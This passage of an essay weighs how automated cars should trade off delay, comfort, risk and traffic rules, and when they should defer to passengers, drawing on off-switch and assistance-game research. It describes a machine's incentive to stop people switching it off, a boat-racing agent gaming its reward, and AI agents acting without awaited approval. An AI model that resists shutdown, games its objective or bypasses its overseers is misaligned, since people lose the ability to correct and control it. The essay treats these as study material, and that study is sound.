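To see how weights determine the answer, suppose a team scores the two main options as follows, where W is the penalty for crossing the line. The numbers are only illustrative.

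| Option | Delay | Cyclist's discomfort | Expected harm | Crossing the line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Overtake | 0 | 0 | 10 | W | 10 + W |

The car overtakes when 10 + W is less than 50, that is, when W is below 40. On every road where the other scores are the same, all cars with this software cross the line if an engineer sets W at 39 and wait if the engineer sets it at 41.

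The car can still respond to some differences between roads. Near a blind bend, the software might raise expected harm from 10 to 30, and with W at 35 the car would wait. But the penalty for delay stays at 30 whatever the passenger's reason for hurrying.

A strict ranking also needs a number like W. If expected harm ranks first, overtaking always loses, because 10 is more than 0. The car would then refuse to pass almost anything, since almost any pass adds a little risk. To prevent this, the designers have to decide how much risk to treat as zero, and that threshold serves much the same purpose as W.

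### Breaking traffic rules for safety

The law forbids crossing a double line, so it may seem odd for a car to weigh doing so against other objectives. In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) asked whether vehicles at Level 3 and above should ever break traffic rules to reduce danger. They considered speeding and mounting the pavement, and drew on a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales with 178 respondents, including manufacturers, police forces, charities and members of the public.

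Some respondents would never let a car speed. They argued that any tolerance would become the new limit, and that a car shouldn't begin a manoeuvre that it can complete only by speeding. Others would allow speeding briefly, for example to finish overtaking before meeting an oncoming vehicle, or to avoid braking sharply where the limit drops. Some suggested a maximum of 5 or 10 seconds. But respondents would not let a car speed just because a passenger asked, which suggests they wouldn't accept the commuter's meeting as a reason.

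A majority would let a car mount the pavement as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority would also allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, and about a third would allow it to keep traffic moving. British law already excuses drivers who mount the pavement to save a life or in a similar emergency, so the car would have to recognise an emergency.

Reed and colleagues reject strict rule-following because obeying a rule is sometimes more dangerous than breaking it, and because the law requires drivers to use judgement. The operator of a car that drives at exactly the speed limit in terrible weather could still face a charge of careless driving. Human drivers have some discretion, and the police overlook most small breaches, but an automated vehicle records its own speed, so every breach leaves evidence.

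They also reject writing new traffic rules just for automated vehicles. Respondents couldn't agree even on these two fairly simple cases, and nobody can list in advance every combination of road surface, speed, pedestrians and emergency in which a car should mount the pavement. This is a good argument against relying on a complete list of rules, but a weaker one against adding a few. Britain's exception for overtaking slow cycles, for example, settles many cases even though it misses some.

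### Goal functions and augmented utilitarianism

Reed and colleagues want an ethical goal function instead. Legislators would specify how much each kind of harm or benefit counts, and the car would calculate which available action scores best. Speeding would be acceptable when it scored better than the alternatives. They suggest that an international body create the general framework and that each country fill in its own values, with an elected minister answerable for them. Manufacturers could still make their cars sportier or more comfortable within those limits.

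This proposal is based on augmented utilitarianism, an ethical theory that Aliman and Kester (2019) first developed in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* for AI systems much more powerful than those in cars. They were worried that such a system would follow its goal literally but in a way nobody wanted. In one well-known example, people ask an AI to make them smile and it paralyses their faces into a permanent grin. Aliman and Kester attribute this problem partly to defining goals only by the final outcome, without considering how people would react to the way it came about.

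Augmented utilitarianism therefore scores four things:

- the agent, meaning who is acting and with what intentions, which is the focus of virtue ethics;
- the action itself, which is the focus of ethics based on duties;
- the outcome, which is all that classical utilitarianism looks at;
- the experiencer, meaning the person who judges the whole episode by imagining it or going through it in a simulation.

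Aliman and Kester call the framework non-normative. It helps a society work out what it should want a machine to do, given its chosen goals, but doesn't specify what is good. They suggest using virtual reality to let people experience possible futures before scoring them, because people are bad at predicting how they will feel.

For the car behind the cyclist, a function based only on outcomes might count injuries and minutes. An augmented one could also include the illegality of overtaking and how the episode feels to someone who imagines being the cyclist. Gros and colleagues have taken some steps towards such a function. They list attributes such as physical damage, psychological damage, moral responsibility, legality and damage to the vehicle. They propose asking a broad sample of the public to rank these in high-risk and low-risk scenarios and to add any that are missing. The named attributes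 cover crossing the double line and the cyclist's stress, but someone would have to add the passenger's lateness.

Reed and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody had yet supplied an ethical goal function for cars, and Gros and colleagues offer only a method for making one. It's therefore hard to say how well these functions would work. Gros and colleagues also claim that augmented utilitarianism escapes certain impossibility theorems, which show that no ranking of outcomes can satisfy a handful of plausible ethical principles at once. That may be true, because in augmented utilitarianism the ranking also depends on how people react to the way an outcome comes about. But people react differently, and someone still has to decide how to combine their reactions into one score. The car then compares totals much as it does in the table above.

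### Learning from human drivers

Tesla has largely stopped trying to write such values down. Its driving software is a single neural network, trained on human driving, that turns camera video into driving commands. Teslarati, a trade news site, reports that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, described everyday driving as full of "mini-trolley problems", such as whether to briefly enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. Elluswamy wrote that robots trained on human data learn values "aligned with what humans value."

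Chang and colleagues describe a case very similar to the cyclist one, in which a Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, putting comfort ahead of staying on the correct side of the road. Nobody at Tesla needed to choose a W for this, but the network still makes a trade-off, which is presumably as fixed between software updates as a written rule. To find out what the trade-off is, an engineer has to test the car in many different situations.

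In 2024, Gros and colleagues criticised learned driving systems for more than their lack of explicit values. They claimed that these systems can't adapt to situations unlike their training data, that nobody can explain their decisions or easily undo the effects of bad examples, and that they may favour efficiency over safety without anyone realising. Their main example was GAIA-1, by the British company Wayve. But GAIA-1 generates driving videos by predicting what comes next, so its design is weak evidence of how Wayve's cars choose a path.

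The claim about adaptability now looks much too strong. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) describes a robotaxi service in Austin that runs on cameras and AI, and by early 2026 it was operating with no safety driver. City streets constantly produce situations that differ somewhat from the training data, and a network that couldn't cope with them would be unusable. It's therefore no longer plausible that learned driving can't work in principle, although a company's account of its own product isn't a safety study and doesn't establish how well these cars handle rare emergencies.

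The claim about transparency has held up better. Hajieghrary and colleagues wrote in 2026 that learned planners scale well but offer auditors little information about individual rules. If a regulator asks where the double-line rule ranks, a company with a rulebook can point to its place in the list, while a company with an end-to-end network has to answer with test results. Test results may be better evidence of what the car will do, but they don't show that anyone decided the car should do it, or why.

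Some proposals combine the two approaches. Gros and colleagues would keep neural networks for recognising objects and predicting movements, but use a written goal function to choose between actions. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) instead proposes training a separate component on people's feedback about ethical choices, because a fixed reward function is brittle. One version is utilitarian and another is Kantian. Someone still has to choose a version and decide whose feedback to use before the car drives.

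### The case for settling it in advance

The case for fixing objectives of this kind is strong, although critics say they leave out many of the reasons people have for their driving decisions.

Other road users need to know what a car will do. Reed and colleagues cite a study in which other drivers hit automated vehicles from behind 4.8 times as often as they hit conventional ones, probably in part because the automated vehicles stopped at junctions in ways people didn't expect. A car that follows a fixed rule can still surprise people, but they can learn its behaviour over time. For example, a cyclist can learn that these cars never squeeze past, which wouldn't be possible if each car's behaviour depended on its passenger's mood.

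Fixed objectives also protect people outside the car. Neither a late commuter nor a customer who pays extra can make the car take slightly more risk with a cyclist. The German ban is also easier to enforce in such a system, because a planner that never receives anyone's age can't weigh it. It's much harder to be sure that age played no part when a human decides in a hurry or a network processes images of pedestrians' faces.

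Testing also depends on fixed objectives. Chang and colleagues used software to search 200 common traffic scenarios and 27 near-accidents, reconstructed from Californian collision reports, for conditions in which a driving program breaks its rules. The ranking let them measure how serious each failure was. If a person can change the car's priorities on the road, testers have to test that person too, because the car may no longer have the priorities it was tested with.

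The argument about democracy is probably the strongest. A decision about how much risk cyclists should bear for faster journeys affects everyone who uses the road, and legislatures already make such decisions when they set speed limits. The public can read and debate a written objective before any car acts on it, and cyclists have the same say as passengers.

Liability is also clearer, because after a crash the manufacturer can show which objective the car was following and how it applied, and a court can ask who approved it. This helps to satisfy the tracing condition. But a company that sets W below 40 has stated in writing that its cars will illegally cross the line whenever they are behind a slow cyclist on an otherwise clear road, and each car will record itself doing so. Unless legislators take responsibility for W, the company's lawyers will want it set very high, even where crossing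 the line would be better for everyone on the road.

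## Can objectives set in advance capture people's reasons for driving decisions?

If a legislature set W, the penalty for crossing the double line, after a long and fair public debate, the company's lawyers would have no reason to push for a higher penalty. The car could still do the wrong thing behind the cyclist, because the legislators couldn't see the road, the traffic or the passenger W would apply to when they chose it.

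### Three ways a fixed objective can fail

The objective may omit a reason altogether. Suppose an ambulance with its siron on comes up behind the car while it is trailing the cyclist. The ambulance has to pass both the car and the cyclist on a road where nobody can see far ahead. A careful human driver would make room, perhaps by passing the cyclist and pulling in. If no term in the car's cost function covers ambulances, the car treats this one like any other vehicle and keeps trailing the cyclist. Car companies have presumably thought of ambulances, but they are less likely to have thought of a farmer on the verge waving traffic back from a loose horse.

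The objective may also include a reason but give it the wrong weight in a particular situation. In the illustrative cost table, the cyclist's discomfort counted for 20 points if the car stayed behind. That might be about right for half a minute on a flat road, but it is probably too low for five minutes on a climb, with the cyclist out of breath and looking back at the car.

People's reasons may change after someone has set the objective. This can happen during a trip, for example if a passenger's meeting moves to the afternoon and they are no longer in a hurry. It can also happen over years. If many more people in a town start cycling, residents may come to think that drivers should wait behind cyclists, but automated cars will keep overtaking them until someone changes the software.

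These failures need different remedies, even though each makes the car pass when it should have waited or wait when it should have passed. Somebody has to notice what is missing to fix an omission. Designers need to know how much a reason matters in different situations to fix a wrong weight, and somebody has to ask people again to keep up with change.

### What 18 experts thought a car should consider

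The Delft interviews that used the cyclist scene also give some idea of how many reasons a driving objective would need to cover. Suryana and colleagues contacted 35 experts, first through their professional networks and then through recommendations, and 18 agreed to take part. Twelve were academics and six worked in industry, and their fields included motion planning, law, ethics and traffic psychology. Each expert worked through an online questionnaire on a video call while a researcher listened, mostly in silence.

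Before the experts saw the cyclist, they answered open questions about what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre and which moral aspects mattered. The researchers coded the answers separately, settled their disagreements by discussion, and arrived at 13 categories of reasons. The last column of the table below compares these categories with the terms in the ordinary planner's cost.

| Category | Example from the interviews | Term in the ordinary planner's cost |
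|---|---|---|
| Safety | Leave extra room where something blocks the view | Closeness to obstacles |
| Regulatory compliance | Treat traffic law as a baseline | Prohibited areas |
| Comfort | Avoid harsh braking | Lack of smoothness |
| Efficiency | Balance safety against getting there | Length, in part |
| Social legitimacy | Drive courteously and don't seem threatening | None |
| Fairness and equality | Give pedestrians and passengers equal consideration | None |
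| Interaction with people | Slow down visibly so a pedestrian knows they can cross | None |
| Local culture and norms | Adapt to how people yield in that region | None |
| User and public acceptance | Drive so that passengers feel safe | None |
| Environment | Keep traffic flowing to cut emissions | None |
| Continuous control | Keep monitoring the road on quiet stretches | Not a trade-off between paths |
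| Driver and system readiness | Don't rely on the driver staying alert | Not a trade-off between paths |
| Handing back control | Warn the driver clearly and in good time | Not a trade-off between paths |

Ten of these categories are relevant to choosing a path, and the ordinary planner has terms for at most four of them. More elaborate objectives would cover more, but the interviews give reason to doubt that any list is complete. Five of the 13 categories came from a single expert each: the environment, acceptance, continuous control, readiness and handing back control. A nineteenth expert might well have added another, and a small team of engineers at one company would probably have missed several.

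Most of the 18 experts' answers about the cyclist were predictions, but six experts volunteered that the car should overtake despite the line. One, the only specialist in law, said it should stay behind. The six are a clear majority of those who said what the car should do, but only a third of all the experts. The count of six is also a little uncertain, because Suryana and colleagues include a human-factors researcher whom they elsewhere describe as an advocate of strict rule-following.

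Those who favoured overtaking argued that a car stuck at cycling speed disrupts traffic, stresses the cyclist, frustrates the passenger and causes extra emissions. Some set safety conditions. One wanted the car to keep an adequate distance from the cyclist, and two who expected the driver to take over said that the opposite lane had to be empty or that the driver would pass only if it endangered nobody. Suryana and colleagues turn answers like these into a general policy. Safety always comes first and the car obeys the law by default, but it may depart from the law when a rule gets in the way of something important and safety is fully maintained.

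It is unclear whether the scene in the video meets that last condition, because the car can't predict with certainty that the opposite lane will stay empty. Applied strictly, the policy might forbid the manoeuvre that six experts recommended. One of the six said that a car allowed no risk might never move, so somebody still has to decide how much risk counts as safe.

The experts also used safety to support opposite actions. A researcher in motion planning thought staying behind the cyclist would avoid a risky manoeuvre, while a safety consultant thought it would disrupt traffic and so create risk. Another expert observed that staying behind another road user may be safe at first but become less safe over time. Ranking safety first therefore doesn't determine what the car should do. The car needs to estimate the risks of both staying behind and overtaking, and update those estimates as time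 passes. An objective that counts only the risk of overtaking will give safety the wrong weight.

Interviews like these work well for finding reasons but not for measuring how common they are. The researchers recruited largely through people they knew and didn't include regulators or insurers. Nobody took part specifically as a cyclist, though the seven who work in the Netherlands have probably cycled a good deal. Agreement among six experts out of seven is weak evidence of what share of the public would want the car to cross the line, and even a unanimous panel wouldn't prove that crossing was right.

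### Asking the public: the Moral Machine

Researchers have surveyed far more people about crashes. In June 2016 a team based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine, a website in the form of a game. Visitors saw scenes in which a driverless car could not avoid killing somebody, for example because its brakes had failed, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. The groups at risk differed in nine ways, including their number, age, sex and social status and whether they were crossing legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

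The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Younger characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than older ones. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern combines Latin America with France and some territories under French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where people also had a weaker preference for humans over pets.

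The survey found that people in poorer countries and in countries with a weaker rule of law were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, which has some bearing on the double line. If the importance of a traffic rule varies between countries, a value of W that suits one will be wrong in another. The evidence is indirect, because the survey was about rule-breaking by pedestrians, not by the car. It also didn't ask about delay or discomfort, so nobody could use it to set weights for them in the cyclist case.

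Awad and colleagues offered their results as information for policymakers but said they should not be the final word, partly because the respondents were self-selected. Critics objected to even this limited role. *Nature* published a letter by Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) titled *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. *The Immoral Machine* (2019) attacks the whole plan of identifying the public's moral preferences and programming cars to match them, and calls its assumptions "breathtakingly reckless".

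Some researchers proposed basing automated decisions on votes of this kind, as Rigley (2022) explains in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, which summarises a critique by Hubert Etienne. Etienne objects that clicks record what people prefer but don't establish what a car should do, and that adding up quick, uninformed reactions isn't a form of reasoning. The objection matters in practice because, according to *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019), the data favoured the fit and wealthy over people who were old, overweight or homeless, a preference hardly anyone would want in a specification. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) adds that people who test a car's decisions against trolley cases misunderstand what philosophers use such dilemmas for.

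These objections count against using raw votes as a specification, but not against consulting the public. A legislature also adds up votes, but unlike the Moral Machine, it does so after a debate in which people hear each other's reasons and can change their minds.

The way a survey presents its questions can affect the answers. The psychologists Bigman and Gray asked people whether cars should save children, save the elderly or treat their lives equally, and about 80% chose equality, which the Moral Machine had not offered as an option. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, point out that the first two answers contained the word "kill" and the third did not. When Bigman and Gray made the wording more even, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Awad and colleagues also had data from 585,531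 users who used sliders to show how much each factor should count, and these users still tended to favour the young. But each slider started at a position calculated from the user's earlier choices, which may have influenced where they left it.

Awad and colleagues acknowledge that people may have "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified". Such preferences would also make it difficult for a public body to set W by survey. It could ask whether a car should break the law to save its passenger two minutes, or whether a car should sit behind a bicycle when the other lane is empty. Both questions are about the same manoeuvre, but they would probably get different answers. Near the tipping point, even a small difference in W changes what every car does.

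### Do people give the same answer twice?

Most surveys of moral preferences ask each person only once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, checked whether people would give the same answers again. They showed participants pairs of fictional patients who both needed a kidney, with details such as how many years of life each would gain, and asked who should get the only kidney available. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, in a shuffled layout to make them harder to recognise.

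When nearly everyone agreed about a pair of patients, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. On the controversial pairs, they departed from it around 10–18% of the time, and only five of the 52 people in the larger of two studies never did so. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. They did so most often when their other answers suggested they saw the two patients as nearly equal.

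Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. In the larger study, two models of the same person on different days agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, only a little more than models of two different people, which agreed on about 73%. Some of the disagreement comes from the modelling, since simulated participants who followed one rule perfectly reached only 89%.

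Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people who completed at least three sessions, and found that answers to repeated pairs changed 6–20% of the time. They also trained AI models to predict each person's choices. One type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent way of deciding were both unstable than for stable people. In three of the four tests, errors for this unstable group also grew as more questions passed since the training session.

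Some participants relied on fewer details in later sessions. A designer should ignore this change if the participants were getting tired, but should favor their later answers if they were working out what they cared about. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which happened from a record of people's choices alone, and would also have to ask people for their reasons.

Neither study asked about driving, and Boerstler and colleagues say that choices about automated vehicles might give very different results. People's views on overtaking may be steadier than their views on kidney allocation, because many drivers have passed hundreds of cyclists and few have ever allocated a kidney. But Boerstler and colleagues also cite earlier research in which 8–20% of participants changed their answers to trolley-style dilemmas, so the instability isn't limited to kidney allocation.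 If the most finely balanced decisions are the least stable in driving too, people would probably be very consistent about making room for an ambulance and much less consistent about whether a two-minute delay justifies crossing the line.

Two weeks of wavering is weak evidence that people's values change. It matters more for the weights, because a survey that asks once will record some answers that people would have reversed the next day. A large sample removes part of the problem. Suppose 60% of the public would usually want the car to overtake, and everyone gives the opposite of their usual answer 15% of the time, at random. The survey will then find

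0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.57

or 57% in favour. The majority survives but looks smaller than it is. That does no harm if the survey only decides which side wins, but it distorts a weight that designers calculate from the size of the majority. And if a car follows the priorities of a single owner, there is no crowd to average over.

### Why every objective has gaps

Economists and lawyers faced a version of this problem long before automated planners existed. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's objective to a contract. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible situation, which real contracts rarely do. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer promises $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. Neither party meant the seller to owe peas after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer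 to pay for rotten ones, but the contract states no such exceptions.

The reasons for such gaps apply fairly directly to automated vehicles. Designers may leave out a rule for a loose horse because nobody can think of everything. Developing and testing a rule also costs money, so a company might think of the horse and still decide to have its engineers work on something else.

Other facts matter but are hard to verify. A passenger on the way to hospital has a much better reason to overtake than one on the way to a meeting. But if the car relaxes its rules for anyone who reports an emergency, many late commuters will falsely report one. The designers may therefore deliberately leave emergencies out of the car's objectives, even though they know emergencies matter.

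People also leave gaps in contracts because they expect to know more later. They plan to renegotiate, or to let a court fill in the missing term if a dispute arises. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in an AI system's objective are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They mention a system that OpenAI trained to earn points in a boat-racing game, which learned to score highly by circling the targets without finishing the race.

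Contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. If the commuter hired a chauffeur and asked only to be at the office by nine, the chauffeur would still make way for an ambulance, and neither would think this broke the agreement. A planner with a cost function has only the terms people gave it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want researchers to build AI that can fill gaps from culture and law as people do. A network trained on recordings of human driving may already do this to some extent, since it could learn to make room for ambulances without a written rule. But its makers can check this only in situations they think of.

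The argument convincingly shows that gaps exist, but not how often a car will meet one or how much harm will follow. Driving is much narrower than commerce, and many gaps will be trivial. The argument also gives no reason to prefer asking a human on the spot over other ways of completing a contract. A software update resembles renegotiation, and an authority that rules on disputed cases resembles a court.

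### What defenders of fixed objectives can reply

Defenders can say that these problems call for better objectives, not for abandoning them. Designers could add a term for emergency vehicles, model the cyclist's discomfort as growing with every minute, and make the penalty for crossing depend on the car's range of view. Augmented utilitarianism would go further and score how people experience the whole episode. A richer function would resolve most complaints about wrong weights, provided that the sensors can detect the relevant facts. Designers could also add any missing reason that somebody has noticed, but not one that nobody has thought of or that people will only acquire later.

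Accounting for context also means that someone has to choose more numbers. A simple weighted sum of the ten path-related reasons from the interviews needs ten weights. If the importance of each reason can depend on each of the others, there are another 45 pairs to consider, and the people designers consult will waver on the close calls. Accounting for context may bring a modest benefit in ordinary traffic, as it did when Chang and colleagues reordered their driving rules for each scenario.

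Another reply is that it may matter less if a car misses a reason than if it is unpredictable. Several of the Delft experts valued rule-following partly because it makes a car predictable. The reply is persuasive when the missed reason is minor. A car that follows the cyclist at half its normal speed for four minutes loses two minutes, and most commuters can accept that delay.

A predictable car can therefore be acceptable despite many omissions and wrong weights in its objectives, but only when little is at stake. The same two minutes could matter a great deal to a patient in the ambulance. Other people don't always expect strict obedience, either. An AI ethicist among the experts thought that human drivers would find it "stupid" for a car to stay behind the cyclist when the opposite lane was empty. Predictability also doesn't keep objectives up to date, since a car can predictably act on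 priorities that people have abandoned. At most, it is a reason to revise those priorities slowly and announce the revisions.

Defenders of fixed objectives can also use the kidney studies against human input. If people are as changeable about overtaking as about kidneys, a commuter who decides each time may pass the cyclist on Monday and wait on Thursday, even though road conditions are the same. The choice matters to the cyclist even if the commuter is nearly indifferent. This is a good reply to the complaint about wrong weights, because people who judge case by case would also get some weights wrong. It also weakens the complaint about change, since a fixed objective should ignore random changes of mind. Someone still has to revise the objective when the change is real and lasting.

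The reply doesn't work for omissions. People in the kidney studies were about 99% consistent when the answer was clear, and making room for an ambulance is a clear case. If driving follows the same pattern, human judgement will be most reliable when the car has missed something obvious to anyone in the front seat, and least reliable when the reasons are finely balanced, as they are for a commuter running two minutes late.

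## When should a car defer to a person instead of following its own objective?

If people judge clear cases well and close calls badly, a car should defer to the person in the front seat only some of the time. AI safety researchers have studied when a machine should defer to a person. They didn't develop their models for traffic, but a designer can apply them to overtaking by estimating a few things, such as how often the person is wrong and the downside of asking.

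### The off-switch game

The models began with a concern about much more capable machines. A machine that pursues a goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this problem as a simple game in which a machine has a possible action and three options. It can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off. The machine aims to do what is best for the person but doesn't know exactly what the action is worth to them.

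If the person always judges correctly, waiting for their decision is never worse than the machine's other options, because they allow good actions and stop bad ones. Waiting is better whenever the machine has any doubt about whether the action is good or bad. If the machine is certain of the action's value, waiting has no advantage, and a person who sometimes judges wrongly can only make the outcome worse.

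The ordinary planner is in roughly this position because it makes no allowance for W, the penalty for crossing the line, being wrong. Under its model, the passenger's input carries no information about W. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, however, that even a machine with an exact model of what a person wants may lack a fact that the person has. For example, a passenger who has spotted an ambulance can give the car useful information whatever the value of W.

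For cars, the game mainly helps designers decide when the car should ask and what it should do with the answer. This doesn't require assuming that today's cars will disable their brake pedals.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose that overtaking the cyclist, counting everyone's interests and the broken rule, is worth +2 with probability 0.7 and −4 with probability 0.3. Staying behind is worth 0. The car can't tell from its sensors whether this is a good case or a bad one, so the best it can do alone is overtake:

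0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−4) = 0.2

If it asks someone who always judges rightly, it overtakes only in the good cases:

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4

Now suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, and asking costs c in delay and distraction. Asking is then worth

0.7 × 2 × (1 − e) + 0.3 × (−4) × e − c = 1.4 − 2.6e − c

If asking is free, it beats acting alone as long as e is below about 46%, so even a fairly poor judge is worth consulting. Above that rate, a refusal is so likely to be a mistake that overtaking still looks better after hearing it. If asking costs 0.8, the person has to be wrong less than about 15% of the time. The results also depend on how confident the car is:

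| Chance that overtaking is good | Best result without asking | Result with a perfect judge | Asking pays if e is below (free) | Asking pays if e is below (c = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 (stay behind) | 1.0 | 33% | 7% |
| 70% | 0.2 (overtake) | 1.4 | 46% | 15% |
| 90% | 1.4 (overtake) | 1.8 | 18% | Never |

Asking a person helps most when the car's own estimate of an action's value is close to zero. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* for estimates that follow a bell curve. Waiting for approval helps when the average estimate lies between −σ²/(2β) and +σ²/(2β), where σ is the spread of the estimate and β measures how erratic the person is. If the person is twice as erratic, the range is half as wide.

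People waver most on close calls, but a decision that is close for the car can be clear to the passenger, who understands at once why a farmer is waving the traffic back. If it is close for both, the passenger's answer will be nearly random, but a wrong answer will do little harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error this way, with mistakes becoming rarer as the stakes rise. With β set to 1 in their formula, a person refuses the +2 overtaking about 12% of the time but approves the −4 one only about 2% of the time. Asking that person is worth about 1.2, before subtracting anything for the inconvenience of asking.

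A late commuter's errors are probably less convenient. If the commuter approves every request, the car gets 0.2, the same as it would without asking, minus the loss from the delay. Some people shouldn't get the choice at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

### Where do the probabilities come from?

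Designers have to supply the 0.7 in this calculation, and Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, thinks this undermines much of the game's appeal. The appeal was that designers wouldn't have to specify the right objective, because an uncertain machine would let people correct it. But when people can give misleading answers, whether the machine defers depends on its starting beliefs, which are presumably just as hard to get right. An engineer who doesn't know whether W should be 39 or 41 has to specify how likely each value is.

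In Neth's example, an AI assistant is considering an expensive hotel whose value to its user is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, while asking a user who judges perfectly is worth 40.5. The assistant will therefore book without asking if the user errs more than about 1.2% of the time. A car that is overconfident that a lane is empty would likewise proceed without deferring, when a passenger's warning about a van would matter most.

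Neth also distinguishes deferring from listening. A machine that listens asks the person but may still go ahead after a "no" if it judges that the person is probably mistaken. A car that did this would do little to reassure its passengers. If the information is free, having it never lowers the expected result for a machine that follows standard decision theory, but a machine that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to have it.

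Designers can't settle when a car should defer just by making it uncertain about everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty makes a machine more likely to defer to a person but, past a certain point, less useful. Usefulness fell faster when the machine had more actions to choose from, as a car in traffic usually does.

### Obeying orders or inferring wishes

A car could also learn from the orders a person gives over time. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared a robot that carries out every order with one that uses past orders to estimate what the person cares about and picks the best action by that estimate. They say a car should certainly defer to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

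If a person sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's model of them is right, a robot that best infers what the person wants does better than one that always obeys. For example, a car might learn from 40 trips that its owner likes to leave cyclists plenty of room, and then refuse a careless order to squeeze past one on the 41st. Inferring preferences improves on obedience more in the long run when the owner is erratic, but the car takes longer to learn what such an owner wants. As the car learns, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only the orders it would have chosen itself.

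A robot that can override orders may do worse than an obedient one when its model of what the person wants is wrong. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that the person cared about, Milli and colleagues gave some robots too few features and others too many. Robots with irrelevant extra features still did better than obedient ones, but those with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than if they had followed orders.

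The ordinary planner has too few features. Suppose the ambulance comes up behind and the driver orders the car onto the verge. On the planner's four terms, the verge is no shorter than the lane, and it is rougher, closer to obstacles and off limits, so no set of penalties makes it the best path. Milli and colleagues prove that an inferring robot never carries out an order unless some set of penalties in its model would make that order the best choice. The car would therefore treat the driver's correct order as a mistake and drive on.

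Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect when a robot's model is missing something. The robot obeys its first few orders, perhaps ten, and checks whether an estimate based on each order alone would have led it to the same action. With a simple estimation method and the right features, the estimate should nearly always lead to the action ordered. If it often doesn't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. The check improved the results of robots with missing features and did no harm to the others. In a car, it would detect a gap in the model if the driver regularly gave orders the model couldn't account for, but it would miss a gap that rarely matters, such as one involving an ambulance that appears once a year.

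They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience. That seems right for a household robot with one owner. It is less convincing for a car, because a passenger's bad order may harm someone else, such as a cyclist.

### Whose answer counts?

In the off-switch game, the person who answers the car's request is also the person whose interests matter. Suppose instead that in the bad 30% of cases the harm falls entirely on the cyclist, while the passenger still gets to work on time. A passenger who judges their own interests perfectly will approve every request, so the car again ends up with 0.2, even though nobody has made a mistake. A cyclist with a veto might refuse every time, which yields 0.

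Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study machines that serve several people with different interests. They warn that impossibility theorems about voting apply to these machines, and that people may misrepresent what they want to get their way. In a follow-up, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, show that people reveal their preferences honestly if they have to earn enough of their reward through their own actions. This doesn't stop commuters from falsely reporting an emergency, since they give up nothing by doing so.

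Cars that would each defer to a person on their own may not defer when that person oversees several of them. Agrawal and colleagues describe two AI agents, each controlling an advertising campaign under the same manager. Either agent alone would wait for approval, but together they both launch without asking. Each rates its own campaign as good and the other's as bad, and waiting risks the manager running only the other campaign. The problem doesn't arise when the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. Overtaking doesn't meet this condition, because one car pulling out can make it dangerous for the next to do the same.

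### When each side knows something different

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. On the road, the car may measure an oncoming van's speed better than any passenger can, while the passenger knows why the trip is urgent. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the two have different information, the machine should sometimes act without asking, even if the person reasons perfectly.

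In one example, an AI assistant has some code that will delete files for a user. Only the user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code is for. Code for the old system fails harmlessly on the new one, but code for the new system crashes a computer running the old one. If the assistant always asks before running the code, a user with the old system has to refuse every time, because the code might crash the computer. The average result is 1. If the assistant runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new one, the average rises to 1.75.

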